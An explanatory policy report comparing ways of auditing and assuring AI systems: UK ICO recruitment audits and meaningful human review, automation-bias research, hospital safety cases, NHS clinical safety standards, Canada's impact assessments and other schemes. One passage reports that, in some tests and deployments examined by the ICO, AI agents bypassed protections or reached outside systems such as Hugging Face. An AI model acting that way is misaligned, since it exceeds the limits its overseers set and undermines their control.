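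Candidates can tell that a tool is in use when they play an assessment game, but some employers used software to score CVs, and applicants can't see what happens to a CV after they upload it. The ICO was therefore too optimistic when it wrote that candidates would know about the tools because their use was self-evident.

All 16 employers agreed to act on the ICO's recommendations, and the regulator has asked them for evidence that they have. They can add the safeguards or have a person meaningfully consider every candidate. The report doesn't name the employers or their tools. The ICO didn't study outcomes, so it can't say how many people the employers wrongly rejected.

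### Whether reviewers correct the software

Having a person read every application will help applicants only if that person notices when the software is wrong. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 528 people screened CVs of matched quality for 16 occupations. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations or neutral ones. When a simulated AI system favoured one race, they favoured the same race in up to 90% of cases. An employer's staff might be more careful because they are filling real vacancies, or less careful if they have 540 applications to get through.

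Expertise helps somewhat. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions, supposedly from an AI system, for grading breast scans. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the 40 test scans.

| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
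| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These people were trained, had full authority over the result and had the evidence in front of them, so they would meet most of the ICO's criteria for meaningful involvement. Even so, the most experienced group graded fewer than half of the scans correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

Other research is more encouraging. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a US child welfare hotline where a technical fault had produced some incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They didn't know about the fault, but they had other information about each family, including what the caller had told them, which may be why they did better than the people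 in the CV experiment. The finding also supports the ICO's advice to give reviewers the original facts, because someone who sees only a score can't check it.

People may also defer to advice in general rather than to software in particular. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands for *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. People were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, they were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants in the third experiment didn't show this pattern. The researchers suggest that a recent scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits had made officials more alert to it. If so, training might have a similar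 effect, though the experiment didn't test that.

A reviewer who often disagrees with the software isn't necessarily a good one. Hoffman, Kahn and Li's *Discretion in Hiring* (2018) examined 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. The more often managers appeared to hire against the test's recommendations, the worse their hires were on average, judged by how long the workers stayed. Some of those managers probably had information that the test didn't capture, but many seem to have been mistaken or biased.

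An auditor therefore can't judge human review by how often staff override the tool. A better method, which the ICO's audit paper suggests, is to mix cases with known answers in with the real ones. If a recruiter reverses four of 20 rejections known to be wrong, she has caught 20% of the mistakes. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%, so the auditor would need to repeat the test or include more cases. Under the draft guidance, organisations should give reviewers authority, training and information, but there is no minimum share of mistakes that reviewers must catch.

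Article 22C may therefore not apply to an employer whose staff read every file but nearly always accept the score. Applicants it rejects would then have no right to request a human review, even though the review they already had may not have helped them. The ICO could reduce this problem by treating a reviewer's persistent failure on test cases as evidence that the reviewer has no real influence.

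### The final guidance and the statutory code

The law firm Arnold & Porter said in its 17 August briefing, *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026), that it expected the final version of the ICO's guidance that summer. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), which accompanied the draft guidance, cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

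The ICO also has to write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Regulations that came into force on 12 May 2026 require the code to cover the use of personal data to develop AI and to make decisions with it, and to deal specifically with children's data. An independent panel will consider the draft, except for matters of national security, before it goes to Parliament. In November 2026 the ICO was still gathering evidence for the code, which Arnold & Porter expects in 2027.

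The code should carry more weight than guidance. Arnold & Porter expects it to have the same status as the ICO's existing codes on data sharing and children's privacy. Under *PART 5 The Information Commissioner* (2018), a part of the Data Protection Act, nobody is liable just for departing from one of those codes. But people can use the codes as evidence, and the courts and the regulator must take any relevant provision into account. That duty covers only events that took place while the provision was in force, so they would not have to consider a 2027 code when an applicant challenges a rejection from 2026.

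If the code included the test of meaningful involvement, an employer whose manager only glanced at low scorers would have to explain to a court why that was good enough. Existing law allows fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### AI agents and their developers

The ICO's test suits a process in which software makes one recommendation and a person considers it. An AI agent, however, might search for candidates, screen their CVs, interview them by text and schedule meetings for the best five. If a manager reviews only those five, everyone the agent dropped is in the same position as the 540 rejected applicants. An examiner would need a record of every stage to find out who was dropped and why.

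On 8 October 2026 the ICO opened a call for evidence on AI agents, which ran until 20 November and made 30 requests. Rijo (2026) counted them by theme in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*. Eight concerned transparency, including summaries of what an agent had done and whose data it had used. Data security, accountability and automated decisions had five each, lawful processing had four, and fairness and the reuse of data for new purposes had three between them.

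In one of its requests on automated decisions, the ICO asked how logs can help organisations comply with the law when a decision has several stages. In another, under security, it asked about logs that record which agent took each action and reveal any tampering. A log like that could show that a manager opened a file for three seconds, or that an agent rejected someone before the manager saw the list. The ICO acknowledged that organisations will need technical measures as well as policy to solve many of the problems with agents. It plans to use the answers in its guidance and in the statutory code.

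The ICO has also questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments of agents. In some reported cases, agents bypassed protections or reached outside systems such as Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that autonomy was "not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

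On the day it opened the call, the ICO announced the results of two years of scrutiny of companies that build large general-purpose models. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI had changed how they handle personal data or had promised to. The changes include clearer information, better ways for people to exercise their rights, and stricter checks on the developers' safeguards. The ICO paused its work with an eleventh company, xAI, when it opened a formal investigation into the company's Grok chatbot.

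The ICO is monitoring whether the ten companies keep their promises. It says that current training practices still make it hard for developers to comply with data protection law, and has raised the problem with the government. An employer that builds a hiring agent on one of these models is responsible for the resulting decisions about applicants, but it can't correct how the developer obtained or used the training data.

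## What the audits leave out about safety

In 2023 the UK government gave regulators five principles for AI, starting with "safety, security, robustness". The technology secretary later asked the ICO how it was applying them. The ICO's response, *Regulating AI* (2024), covers this principle in two paragraphs, both about the security of data. One covers unauthorised access, loss and damage, and two attacks on models. Membership inference reveals whether a person's record was in the training data, and model inversion reconstructs personal data from a model's outputs. The other describes the ICO's work on cyber security with bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre.

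Regulators use the word "safety" for at least four different things:

- *security of data*, so that outsiders can't steal, alter or destroy the records a system uses
- *reliability of outputs*, so that the system is right often enough, even when its inputs are unusual
- *freedom from harm*, so that using the system doesn't injure people physically or psychologically
- *control*, so that people can limit, correct and stop a system that acts on its own

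A secure system can still give wrong answers, and someone can be injured even when the answers are right if staff act on them too late.

### What each method reaches

The ICO's guide to its AI audits lists the questions behind them: whether an organisation uses data fairly, lawfully and transparently, whether people understand that use, and how the organisation keeps the data secure. The 13 areas that an ICO audit can cover reach the four kinds of safety unevenly:

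| Audit areas | Kind of safety they reach |
|---|---|
| Security and integrity; data minimisation | Security of data |
| Statistical accuracy; discrimination and bias; trade-offs; contracts and third parties | Reliability of outputs |
| Data protection risk management | Freedom from harm, if the organisation's risk assessment considers injury |
| Human review; staff training | Control, mainly over single recommendations |
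| Governance | All four indirectly, through records and responsibilities |
| Transparency; lawful basis; individual rights | None directly, though people can use their rights after a mistake |

The third row matters most. The GDPR's preamble lists physical damage as a possible result of processing personal data, so a good data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for a hospital tool should mention injury. The ICO has also used risk assessments in this way, when it investigated how the social media company Snap had assessed the risks of its My AI chatbot, especially to children. But a DPIA starts from the use of data, so it may miss dangers that arise elsewhere, such as from a shortage of nurses.

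Control is the weakest of the four. An auditor can check whether a recruiter can overrule a score, but an AI agent may take dozens of steps before anyone sees a result. The ICO began collecting evidence on agents only in October 2026.

New York's bias audit doesn't cover safety, because its impact ratio doesn't show whether a tool's choices are right. The Dutch framework covers data security through its IT questions and reliability through its questions on models and data, but it doesn't cover physical harm. One of the nine algorithms that the Netherlands Court of Audit examined in 2022 helped decide who was medically fit to drive. It met the framework's requirements, but that doesn't show how many dangerous drivers were approved. The US Government Accountability Office comes closer to covering physical harm by telling agencies to test the whole system as well as its parts.

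The EU's AI Act requires cybersecurity, accuracy, management of risks to health and safety, and a way for a person to stop the system. Its list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage. However, the requirements don't take effect until December 2027 at the earliest.

### A waiting room that passes its audit

A hospital might buy software to rank patients in its emergency department by how urgently they need a doctor. A nurse enters each patient's symptoms, pulse, temperature and blood oxygen on arrival. Its model predicts the chance that the patient needs urgent treatment, and doctors call people from the top of the list.

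The hospital could do well in a data protection audit. It has a legal ground for using the records, tells patients about the software and restricts access to staff who need it. It completed a data protection impact assessment before launch. On past cases, the model beat the hospital's accuracy target, with similar error rates for men and women and for each ethnic group. A trained nurse sees the whole list and can move anyone up.

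Now suppose doctors can see ten patients an hour and a queue has already built up. A man arrives at 6 p.m. with a fever and gets a moderate score. For the next five hours, ten people with higher scores arrive every hour, so the doctors don't reach him. Each of those people was more urgent than he appeared at 6 p.m., so the model has made no mistake. But he has sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and gets worse as he waits. The software still ranks him on his 6 p.m. readings because nobody has entered new ones.

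A hazard is a state of a system that could lead to harm. Here the hazard is that a patient can deteriorate in the queue without anyone reassessing him. Testing the model on past records won't reveal it, because the test scores each patient once and doesn't cover the wait that follows. An alert data protection auditor might notice the problem, since personal data should be up to date where necessary and the man's readings are five hours old. But the auditor would be looking for out-of-date data, and might accept the record because it correctly gives the man's condition on arrival.

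### From hazards to safety requirements

Safety engineers start with the harm and work back to its causes. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, the people assessing a health product go through its functions and ask "what if" questions about each. They can use several standard techniques, such as functional failure analysis, which considers how each function could fail. They record the results in a hazard log, with the possible effect on patients, the controls and a final assessment of the risk. For the waiting room, part of the log might look like this:

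| Hazard | Possible harm | Control | Evidence to collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient gets worse while waiting | Late treatment for sepsis | Nurses repeat the readings every 30 minutes, and a clinician sees everyone within two hours whatever their score | Times of repeat readings on busy nights |
| The software replaces a missing oxygen reading with a normal one | A very ill patient ranks low | The software flags the gap and keeps the patient at the top until a nurse checks | Tests with readings removed |
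| Nurses stop questioning the ranking | Nobody corrects a wrong score | Nurses record their own judgement before they see the score | Test cases with deliberately wrong scores |
| The network fails | Doctors have no list | Staff switch to paper | A timed drill |

Only the second control changes how the software handles a patient's data. The developers could have spent a year improving the model's accuracy without helping the man with sepsis.

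*Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, a study protocol, contrasts risk-based safety arguments with compliance-based ones. Under a compliance-based approach, people assume that a technology is safe if its maker followed certain technical standards. A risk-based argument has to show that the maker understood all the relevant risks and dealt with them sufficiently, which is harder because no checklist can guarantee that a team has identified every risk.

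### The York method, stage by stage

Researchers at the University of York developed a method called AMLAS for carrying a hazard analysis through to a machine-learning model. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages, which run alongside development:

1. *Scope.* The team takes the safety requirements for the whole system and decides which of them the model has to meet. It allows for other safeguards, including human checks, and for people's tendency to trust software too much. In the hospital, staff are responsible for the two-hour limit, and the model is responsible for recognising urgent patients from their readings.
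2. *Safety requirements.* The team turns the model's share into measurable requirements for performance and for robustness to unusual inputs. Some mistakes matter more than others. A car that reads a 40 mph sign as 70 is in more danger than one that reads it as 30. The hospital might require that the model miss no more than 2% of urgent patients, including those with a missing reading.
3. *Data.* The team specifies how relevant, complete, accurate and balanced the data must be, and keeps separate sets for development, internal tests and verification. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a DeepMind model for detecting kidney failure, whose training data came overwhelmingly from men (93.6%). The hospital would need records from winter nights as well as quiet mornings.
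4. *Learning.* Developers build and compare models, record their choices and test the results. In an example from eye clinics, a model wrongly classed urgent referrals as routine 13 times, while one specialist made the same mistake 20 times.
5. *Verification.* People sufficiently independent of the developers check every safety requirement, by tests or by mathematical proof. They use data that the developers have never seen, so that nobody can adjust the model to fit it.
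6. *Deployment.* The team connects the model to the rest of the system and tests it in realistic scenarios. The hospital could simulate a full waiting room, which would expose the problem that the accuracy test missed.

A failure at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. If the model misses too many elderly patients during verification, the team may need to collect more data on them or change the requirement.

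Showing that a model meets a strict requirement takes many cases. Suppose the requirement is a miss rate below 2%, and the verification team tests the model on 149 urgent patients and it misses none. A model with a true miss rate of 2% would pass that test about one time in 20, so the result only just supports the requirement at the usual 95% confidence level. If the model instead missed three of 150 patients, its observed miss rate would be 2%, but its true rate could be as high as about 5%.

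AMLAS doesn't determine whether 2% is acceptable. The team has to take its risk targets from the performance of an existing system, standards, or the views of experts and users. The hospital still chooses its own number, as it could under the ICO's guidance, but has to justify it by the harm a missed patient could suffer. The method also focuses on models trained in advance on labelled examples, so it isn't a ready-made way to check an AI agent.

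Some of the same researchers have since proposed a broader, "balanced, integrated and grounded" argument in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). It treats safety together with ethical issues such as privacy and fairness, while keeping to established safety practice. The waiting room shows why safety and fairness belong in the same argument. When a doctor sees a low-ranked patient because of the two-hour limit, a sicker patient waits a little longer. The hospital could calculate the effect on total risk, but it would also have to decide whether the people who bear the extra risk are being treated fairly.

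### Sketching the safety case

The hospital would bring its argument and evidence together in a safety case. The main claim could be that the software is acceptably safe for ranking adults in this emergency department, with its current staff and procedures. Five smaller claims would support it:

1. The team has found the important hazards. The evidence is the hazard log, the notes of the workshops and incident reports from other hospitals.
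2. The model meets its safety requirements. The evidence is the independent test, with separate results for each age group and for patients with missing readings.
3. The other controls work. The evidence is the times of repeat readings, the network drill and the simulation of a busy night.
4. The remaining risk is acceptable. The evidence is a comparison with how well nurses rank patients without the software, and a senior clinician signs the judgement.
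5. The hospital will notice if any of this changes. The evidence is a plan for monitoring, with a point at which staff stop using the software.

The argument has to include the reasons why each piece of evidence supports its claim, along with the assumptions made. The third claim depends on the assumption that there are enough nurses to repeat the readings every half hour. If the hospital cuts the night shift from four nurses to three, that assumption may no longer hold, even though the software hasn't changed. The hospital would then have to revise the case or change the procedure.

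In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) stress that a safety case should grow with the system from the start of development until the owner retires it. They criticise recent proposals for the most advanced AI systems because these mostly justify a finished system just before release. Aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, not merely because the aircraft didn't crash in tests. If the hospital wrote its safety case after buying the software, it would have to pay the supplier for a redesign to change how the software handles missing readings.

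### The standards for health software

The NHS in England has had standards of this kind since 2009. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 applies to the hospitals and other organisations that use them. Both require a hazard log, a clinical safety case and a clinical safety officer, who must be a senior, registered clinician trained in managing clinical risk. Having separate standards makes sense in the waiting room, because the manufacturer can test how its software handles a missing reading, but only the hospital knows how many nurses work at night. NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018) extended DCB0160 to medical devices, which it had excluded.

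A ranking tool that counts as a medical device may also have to follow ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of such devices. According to the NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*, it covers risks to users and the environment as well as patients, and its documents are mainly for manufacturers and regulators.

Many NHS organisations don't follow their own two clinical safety standards for digital tools. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, sent freedom of information requests to 239 organisations, and 204 replied. The replies covered 14,747 uses of digital tools, counting a product once for each organisation that used it. Where organisations gave information about assurance, 17.3% of the tools had safety cases under both standards, and 70.1% had no documented assurance. Only 13 organisations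 reported both safety cases for every tool.

The figures may be too favourable. Three NHS trusts reported using only three digital tools each, which is implausibly few for a modern hospital trust. If a trust has left a tool off its list, it probably hasn't written a safety case for it either. However, a missing document doesn't prove that a tool is dangerous, and the sample included a lot of software that doesn't use AI.

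The danger is still real. Oskrochi and colleagues mention that an error in matching medical codes caused QRISK2, a calculator that estimates a patient's risk of heart disease, to produce incorrect scores. Clinicians had to review seven years' worth of affected patients. Like the waiting room's missing oxygen reading, this was a fault in how information reached the calculation, and it could have done harm even if the formula was sound.

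No central body monitors compliance with the standards. Health bodies currently have only to "have regard to" them, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, although Oskrochi and colleagues describe them as legal requirements. Changes to the law in July 2025 and February 2026 created a duty to comply and allowed that duty to be extended to IT suppliers. Future versions of the standards will probably use both changes.

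NHS England held 11 focus groups on the standards in the first half of 2025. Every group wanted the standards to stay mandatory and identified gaps, including the governance of AI. They also thought the current ways of checking compliance were insufficient. A public consultation on revising the standards closed in September 2026.

### Should a data regulator leave safety to others?

The ICO's best defence is that it was never meant to regulate safety. It wrote in 2024 that many AI risks, such as the use of AI to develop biological weapons, fall outside data protection law or are better handled by other regulators. Its AI and data science team then had ten full-time specialists. An ICO auditor could hardly judge whether 30 minutes is a safe interval between blood oxygen readings, and a hospital would be in a difficult position if the ICO and the NHS gave it different answers. This defence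 is convincing for health software, where the sensible remedy for the missing safety cases is for health authorities to enforce their own standards.

Relying on sector safety standards works less well where no sector has them. In 2024 the ICO planned to use its sandbox, a scheme that helps organisations develop new uses of data, to support a project on software that identifies people who may be at risk of domestic violence. Suppose a housing association used a tool like that. The software might miss a woman at risk, who might then get no help. Or it might correctly identify her, and her partner might open a leaflet the association posted to her home. A data protection auditor could catch the second danger, because the leaflet would disclose sensitive information to another person, but would be less likely to ask what happens if the only trained member of staff is on holiday when an urgent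 alert arrives. The NHS standards cover health and adult social care, and it's hard to name another regulator that would ask the association for a hazard log.

Audits of benefits software have a similar gap. If a fraud tool leads a benefits office to stop a disabled claimant's payments by mistake, she may go without heating or food and suffer severe distress. An appeal could restore the money months later but couldn't undo the harm. An audit office could investigate, but usually only after the system is in use.

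The ICO also told the government that AI risks didn't need extensive new legislation across all sectors. It preferred that existing regulators get more resources and powers. But extra resources for a health regulator won't help the housing association's tenants. If the ICO stays within its remit and Parliament passes no general law, someone has to notice the uses that no regulator covers.

The ICO's auditors could ask every organisation which hazards it has identified, who is responsible for each one, and which outside body, if any, checks the controls. They wouldn't need to judge the answers, so the ICO wouldn't have to become a safety regulator. A hospital could name its clinical safety officer. A housing association that had made nobody responsible for a hazard would at least find that out before an accident. The ICO has already offered to advise the government on gaps in legislation,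 and it could report the gaps its auditors find as well.

### The case against safety cases

People who write a safety case usually want to show that their system is safe, so they may look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for documents that only rubber-stamp a decision. They recommend basing the safety argument on a systematic search for hazards throughout development.

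Others have suggested that reviewers of advanced AI should also read a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous. A critic writing one might find problems that the safety case missed. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the Ministry of Defence have considered risk cases and rejected them. This isn't a strong objection, because by their own account risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases. The hospital could ask a nurse from another department to write the strongest possible case against using the software.

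Safety cases also take a lot of work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applied AMLAS, a process that produces 34 pieces of safety evidence, to the pedestrian-detection component of an emergency braking system. Under DCB0160, each organisation must assess every tool it uses, even if a neighbouring hospital has already assessed the same product. The median NHS trust in the survey by Oskrochi and colleagues used 49 tools. If each assessment took ten working days, one person would need more than two years to complete them all, and some would be out of date by then. The NHS focus groups favoured stricter requirements for high-risk tools and lighter ones for the rest, which would leave more time to assess a tool like the one in the waiting room.

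The most serious weakness is the lack of evidence that safety cases reduce harm. The UK nuclear industry adopted them in 1965, and aviation, railways and other industries followed. This shows they are workable, but those industries also have inspectors, accident investigations and strict engineering standards, so it is hard to tell how much safety cases contribute to safety. Much of the research on using them for AI comes from York, where the methods originated.

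NHS trusts differ widely in how many of their digital tools have safety cases, so researchers could help settle the question by comparing how often these tools harm patients in trusts with many safety cases and in trusts with few. They couldn't rely on reported incidents alone, since a trust that writes careful safety cases may also report more of its mistakes. They would also have to review a sample of patient records from both groups.

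## How regulators' audits compare with other kinds of assurance

Without waiting for an auditor, a public body that wants software to help decide benefit claims can score the risks itself before launch, get a certificate for how it manages AI, run technical tests or hire an assurance firm. These methods differ in who checks, what evidence they produce and how much they cost.

### How Canada turns a score into safeguards

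Canadian federal departments must complete a questionnaire before they use software to make or support an administrative decision about a client. The questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, currently has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. The department's own staff answer them when design begins and again before launch, and the department publishes the final results.

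The risk answers can add up to 169 points. Questions about data account for 55 of these and questions about the decision's impact for 52. The rest come from questions about the project (22), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8). Mitigation answers are scored separately, up to 77 points. If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from its risk score. The final risk score, as a percentage of 169, puts the system in Level I (up to 25%), Level II (26–50%), Level III (51–75%) or Level IV (76% or more).

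Each level carries its own safeguards. In the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, they included:

| Safeguard | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice | Notice, and published details of how the system works | Same as Level III |
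| Explanation | General account on a website | Reasons with each refusal | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
| Final decision | Software may make it | Software may make it | A person makes it | A person makes it |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

The Government of Canada amended its Directive on Automated Decision-Making on 24 June 2025 to strengthen transparency, testing and the accountability of senior officials, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Its 2024 draft of the changes, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, proposed notices and staff training even at Level I, as well as records of complaints and of decisions that staff overrode.

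Suppose a benefits tool scores 92 risk points, or 54%, and 61 of 77 possible mitigation points, just under 80%. The tool stays in Level III, so an official must make each final decision. One more mitigation point would take it past 80%, and the department would then deduct 15% from the risk score, lowering it to 78.2, or 46%. That would put the tool in Level II, where the software may refuse claims without an official. Good safeguards reduce risk, but a single point shouldn't determine whether an official has to make the final decision.

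Departments that don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But for risk questions, a department that hasn't investigated a danger can get a lower risk score than one that has found it.

### A benefits tool that scored 30

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* apply the method to a real system. New information about a claim for employment insurance can require staff to recalculate the benefit, and about 300,000 such cases arise each year. The department built a model to predict whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. It planned to close the cases where the model predicted no change so officers could concentrate on the others.

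The department gave the tool 30 risk points. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had a maximum of 126. If that was the scale, 30 points is 24%, which falls in Level I, as the department reported, and three more points would have put the tool in Level II. At Level I, it needed no expert review and no notice to claimants.

Data questions supplied 18 of the 30 points. The department answered "little to no impact" to all five questions about effects on rights, dignity, health, income and the environment, and each answer scored one point. It also reported that the model identified claims with no change "at a rate of 90%", and that the worst mistake would be to close the case of someone owed a higher benefit. The 90% could mean precision or recall. If it means precision, and the department closed 100,000 cases, 10,000 of those claimants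 should have had their benefit changed. The department planned random spot checks and would recalculate a benefit if the claimant enquired, but claimants who don't know about the tool have little reason to enquire.

Two of the answers also seem to conflict. The department gave itself four risk points because the tool would connect to other IT systems, and one mitigation point because the information stayed in a system with no connection to any other. An outside reviewer could have asked about the apparent conflict.

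The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* makes checking the questionnaire the reviewer's first task. But only systems in Level II or above get a reviewer, so if a department wrongly places a system in Level I, nobody outside the department has to check it. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* put an AI assistant for the government's backlog of pay cases in Level II, which made a review compulsory.

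Scores from different versions of the form aren't comparable. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a tool described in almost the same words as the insurance model show a score of 27 points and a rating of Level II. A lower score can lead to a higher level only if the maximum possible score was also lower, in this case under 108 points.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)*, an early version of the questionnaire with about 57 questions, was meant to take 35 minutes. The current version has 106 questions and needs a team with several kinds of expertise. A peer review takes longer, perhaps one to three months. The department chooses the reviewers, who should have at least five years of relevant experience and must disclose conflicts of interest, including payment for the review. They assess the documents and, where possible,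 the model, but don't have to reproduce its results. The department publishes the review or a summary before launch.

Reviewers can come from elsewhere in government. In the Government of Canada's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*, data scientists from the foreign ministry checked a model that the immigration department uses to find routine applications and approve their eligibility automatically. The reviewers were outside the project, but both departments answer to the same government.

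The Dutch identity office couldn't find out what its supplier's software did. The directive also addresses this problem by requiring Canadian departments that license proprietary software to secure the government's right to test it and to let outsiders audit it.

### California's risk assessments

California applies a similar idea to private companies. Rules from the California Privacy Protection Agency, in force since January 2026, require a business to assess the risks before it uses technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in significant decisions. Significant decisions include those about jobs, loans, housing, education and health care. As under the ICO's test, a human reviewer counts only if they can interpret the output, consider other relevant information and change the result.

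The business describes its purpose, the data, the benefits, the possible harms and its safeguards. The stated goal is to restrict or stop any processing whose risks to privacy outweigh its benefits, but the business itself weighs them, and no score determines the result. The business must review the assessment at least every three years and update it after a material change. The agency receives summary information and an executive's declaration, and can demand the full document, but the public sees none of this material.

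Under California's rules, businesses have until the end of 2027 to finish their assessments of uses that began before 2026, and the first submissions are due by April 2028, so there is no record yet of whether companies assess themselves honestly. Outsiders can notice contradictions in Canada's forms because they are published, but in California only the agency can.

### A certificate for the organisation

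ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures that govern an organisation's use of AI. The organisation must assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct the faults it finds. It must also justify leaving out any of the 38 controls listed in an annex.

A company that wants a certificate hires a certification body, whose auditors first read the documents and then check whether staff follow them. Certificates normally last three years, with a shorter visit each year. Writing the procedures and keeping the records may cost the company more than the auditors' fees.

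An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence about the organisation, not about any one product. In its 2024 guidance on assurance, the UK government makes this distinction for bias audits, listing ISO/IEC 42001 among the standards for governance and other standards for how much bias is acceptable. A recruitment supplier could hold a certificate and sell a ranking tool that selects half as many women as men, if it had followed its own procedure for assessing and accepting that risk. The certificate is still useful to a buyer, because a supplier with controlled updates and clear responsibilities is more likely to be able to answer an examiner's questions.

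### Test kits and paired testing in Singapore

Singapore began with software called AI Verify, which its media and technology regulator released in 2022. It combines a checklist covering 11 principles with technical tests of fairness, explainability and robustness. A company runs the software on its own premises, so it needn't give its model or data to an outsider. The software is free, but the company needs staff who can prepare test data and interpret the results. The software reports the size of a gap between groups without setting a limit, so the company again decides what is acceptable.

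The original tests suited models that sort cases into categories or predict a number. A chatbot or a program that summarises medical notes is harder to test because it can give many acceptable answers and many wrong ones. In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation and the regulator started a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The applications, from sectors such as health care and finance, included the kind of tool the ICO had left out of its recruitment audits.

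The pilot's report, published that May, had four main lessons:

- Testers and users had to work out which failures mattered in that particular setting, since general benchmarks for language models did not tell them.
- Organisations rarely had suitable test data, so testers had to create realistic, unusual and hostile cases.
- Testing only the final answer could miss the cause of a fault, so testers also needed to examine the steps in between.
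- Testers often used another language model to grade the answers, and needed people to check its grades.

The third lesson would apply to a lender whose system extracts an applicant's income from bank statements and then scores her. A test of the final decision might show that the lender wrongly refused her, but only a test of the extraction step would show that the software had recorded her monthly pay as her annual pay.

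The pilot is good evidence that outside firms can test generative AI in working organisations. But the participants volunteered, and the report mostly describes methods. It doesn't show how often such applications fail or whether testing made them safer.

### The British market for assurance firms

The UK government wants private firms to do much more of this work. It has estimated that 524 companies sell AI assurance in the UK, of which 84 specialise in it. Its September 2025 roadmap for third-party assurance identified weaknesses in the market, including uneven quality, a shortage of skills and poor access to the information assurers need.

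The government considered accrediting firms and certifying their methods, but thought it too early while standards were immature. It chose to start with the people who do the work, for whom a consortium is to draft a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework as a step towards professional certification. The consortium is also to set out what information clients should provide. The government also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

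A code of ethics may discourage the worst practices, but it doesn't require suppliers to open their files. The roadmap created no general duty to commission an assurer or publish the result, so a firm with a poor product can still decline to do either.

### What happened when researchers tried a complete method

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for outside assurers and reports trying it on two systems. The assurer interviews everyone from senior managers to the people the system affects, and collects data, code and documents. The assurer then uses a grid to grade each stage of the project from "lagging" to "industry-leading", once for how the team worked and once for the results. The lowest of the four overall grades means the assurer didn't get enough access to judge.

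The first trial concerned a tool that labelled business documents for a large private company. Four employees said managers had pushed the project because they wanted to be seen using AI, with little evidence that it was feasible. One said the team was "building something that no one was asking for". No test of accuracy or bias would have found these problems. However, the company had already withdrawn the tool, and it is easier to find reasons for a failure once it is known.

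The second trial concerned a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. Of the seven people interviewed, three were end-users. One of them wanted to know how the model affected people but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on the tool, and some people struggled to remember earlier decisions. Kim and colleagues concluded that assurers should start early, before staff leave and mistakes become expensive.

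The researchers did not collect either system's data, performance figures or documents, so they tested only the half of their method that relies on interviews. They also didn't interview anyone who needed housing. Six experts thought the method looked usable, but they had seen only a ten-minute presentation of it. One expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. Part of the funding came from a research centre sponsored by PwC, which sells assurance and so has an interest in the subject, though this doesn't invalidate the results.

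### Whether two auditors would agree

Three of the six experts warned that assurers' skills or judgements could vary. Kim and colleagues report no test in which separate assessors graded the same system, and such tests are hard to find for AI audits in general.

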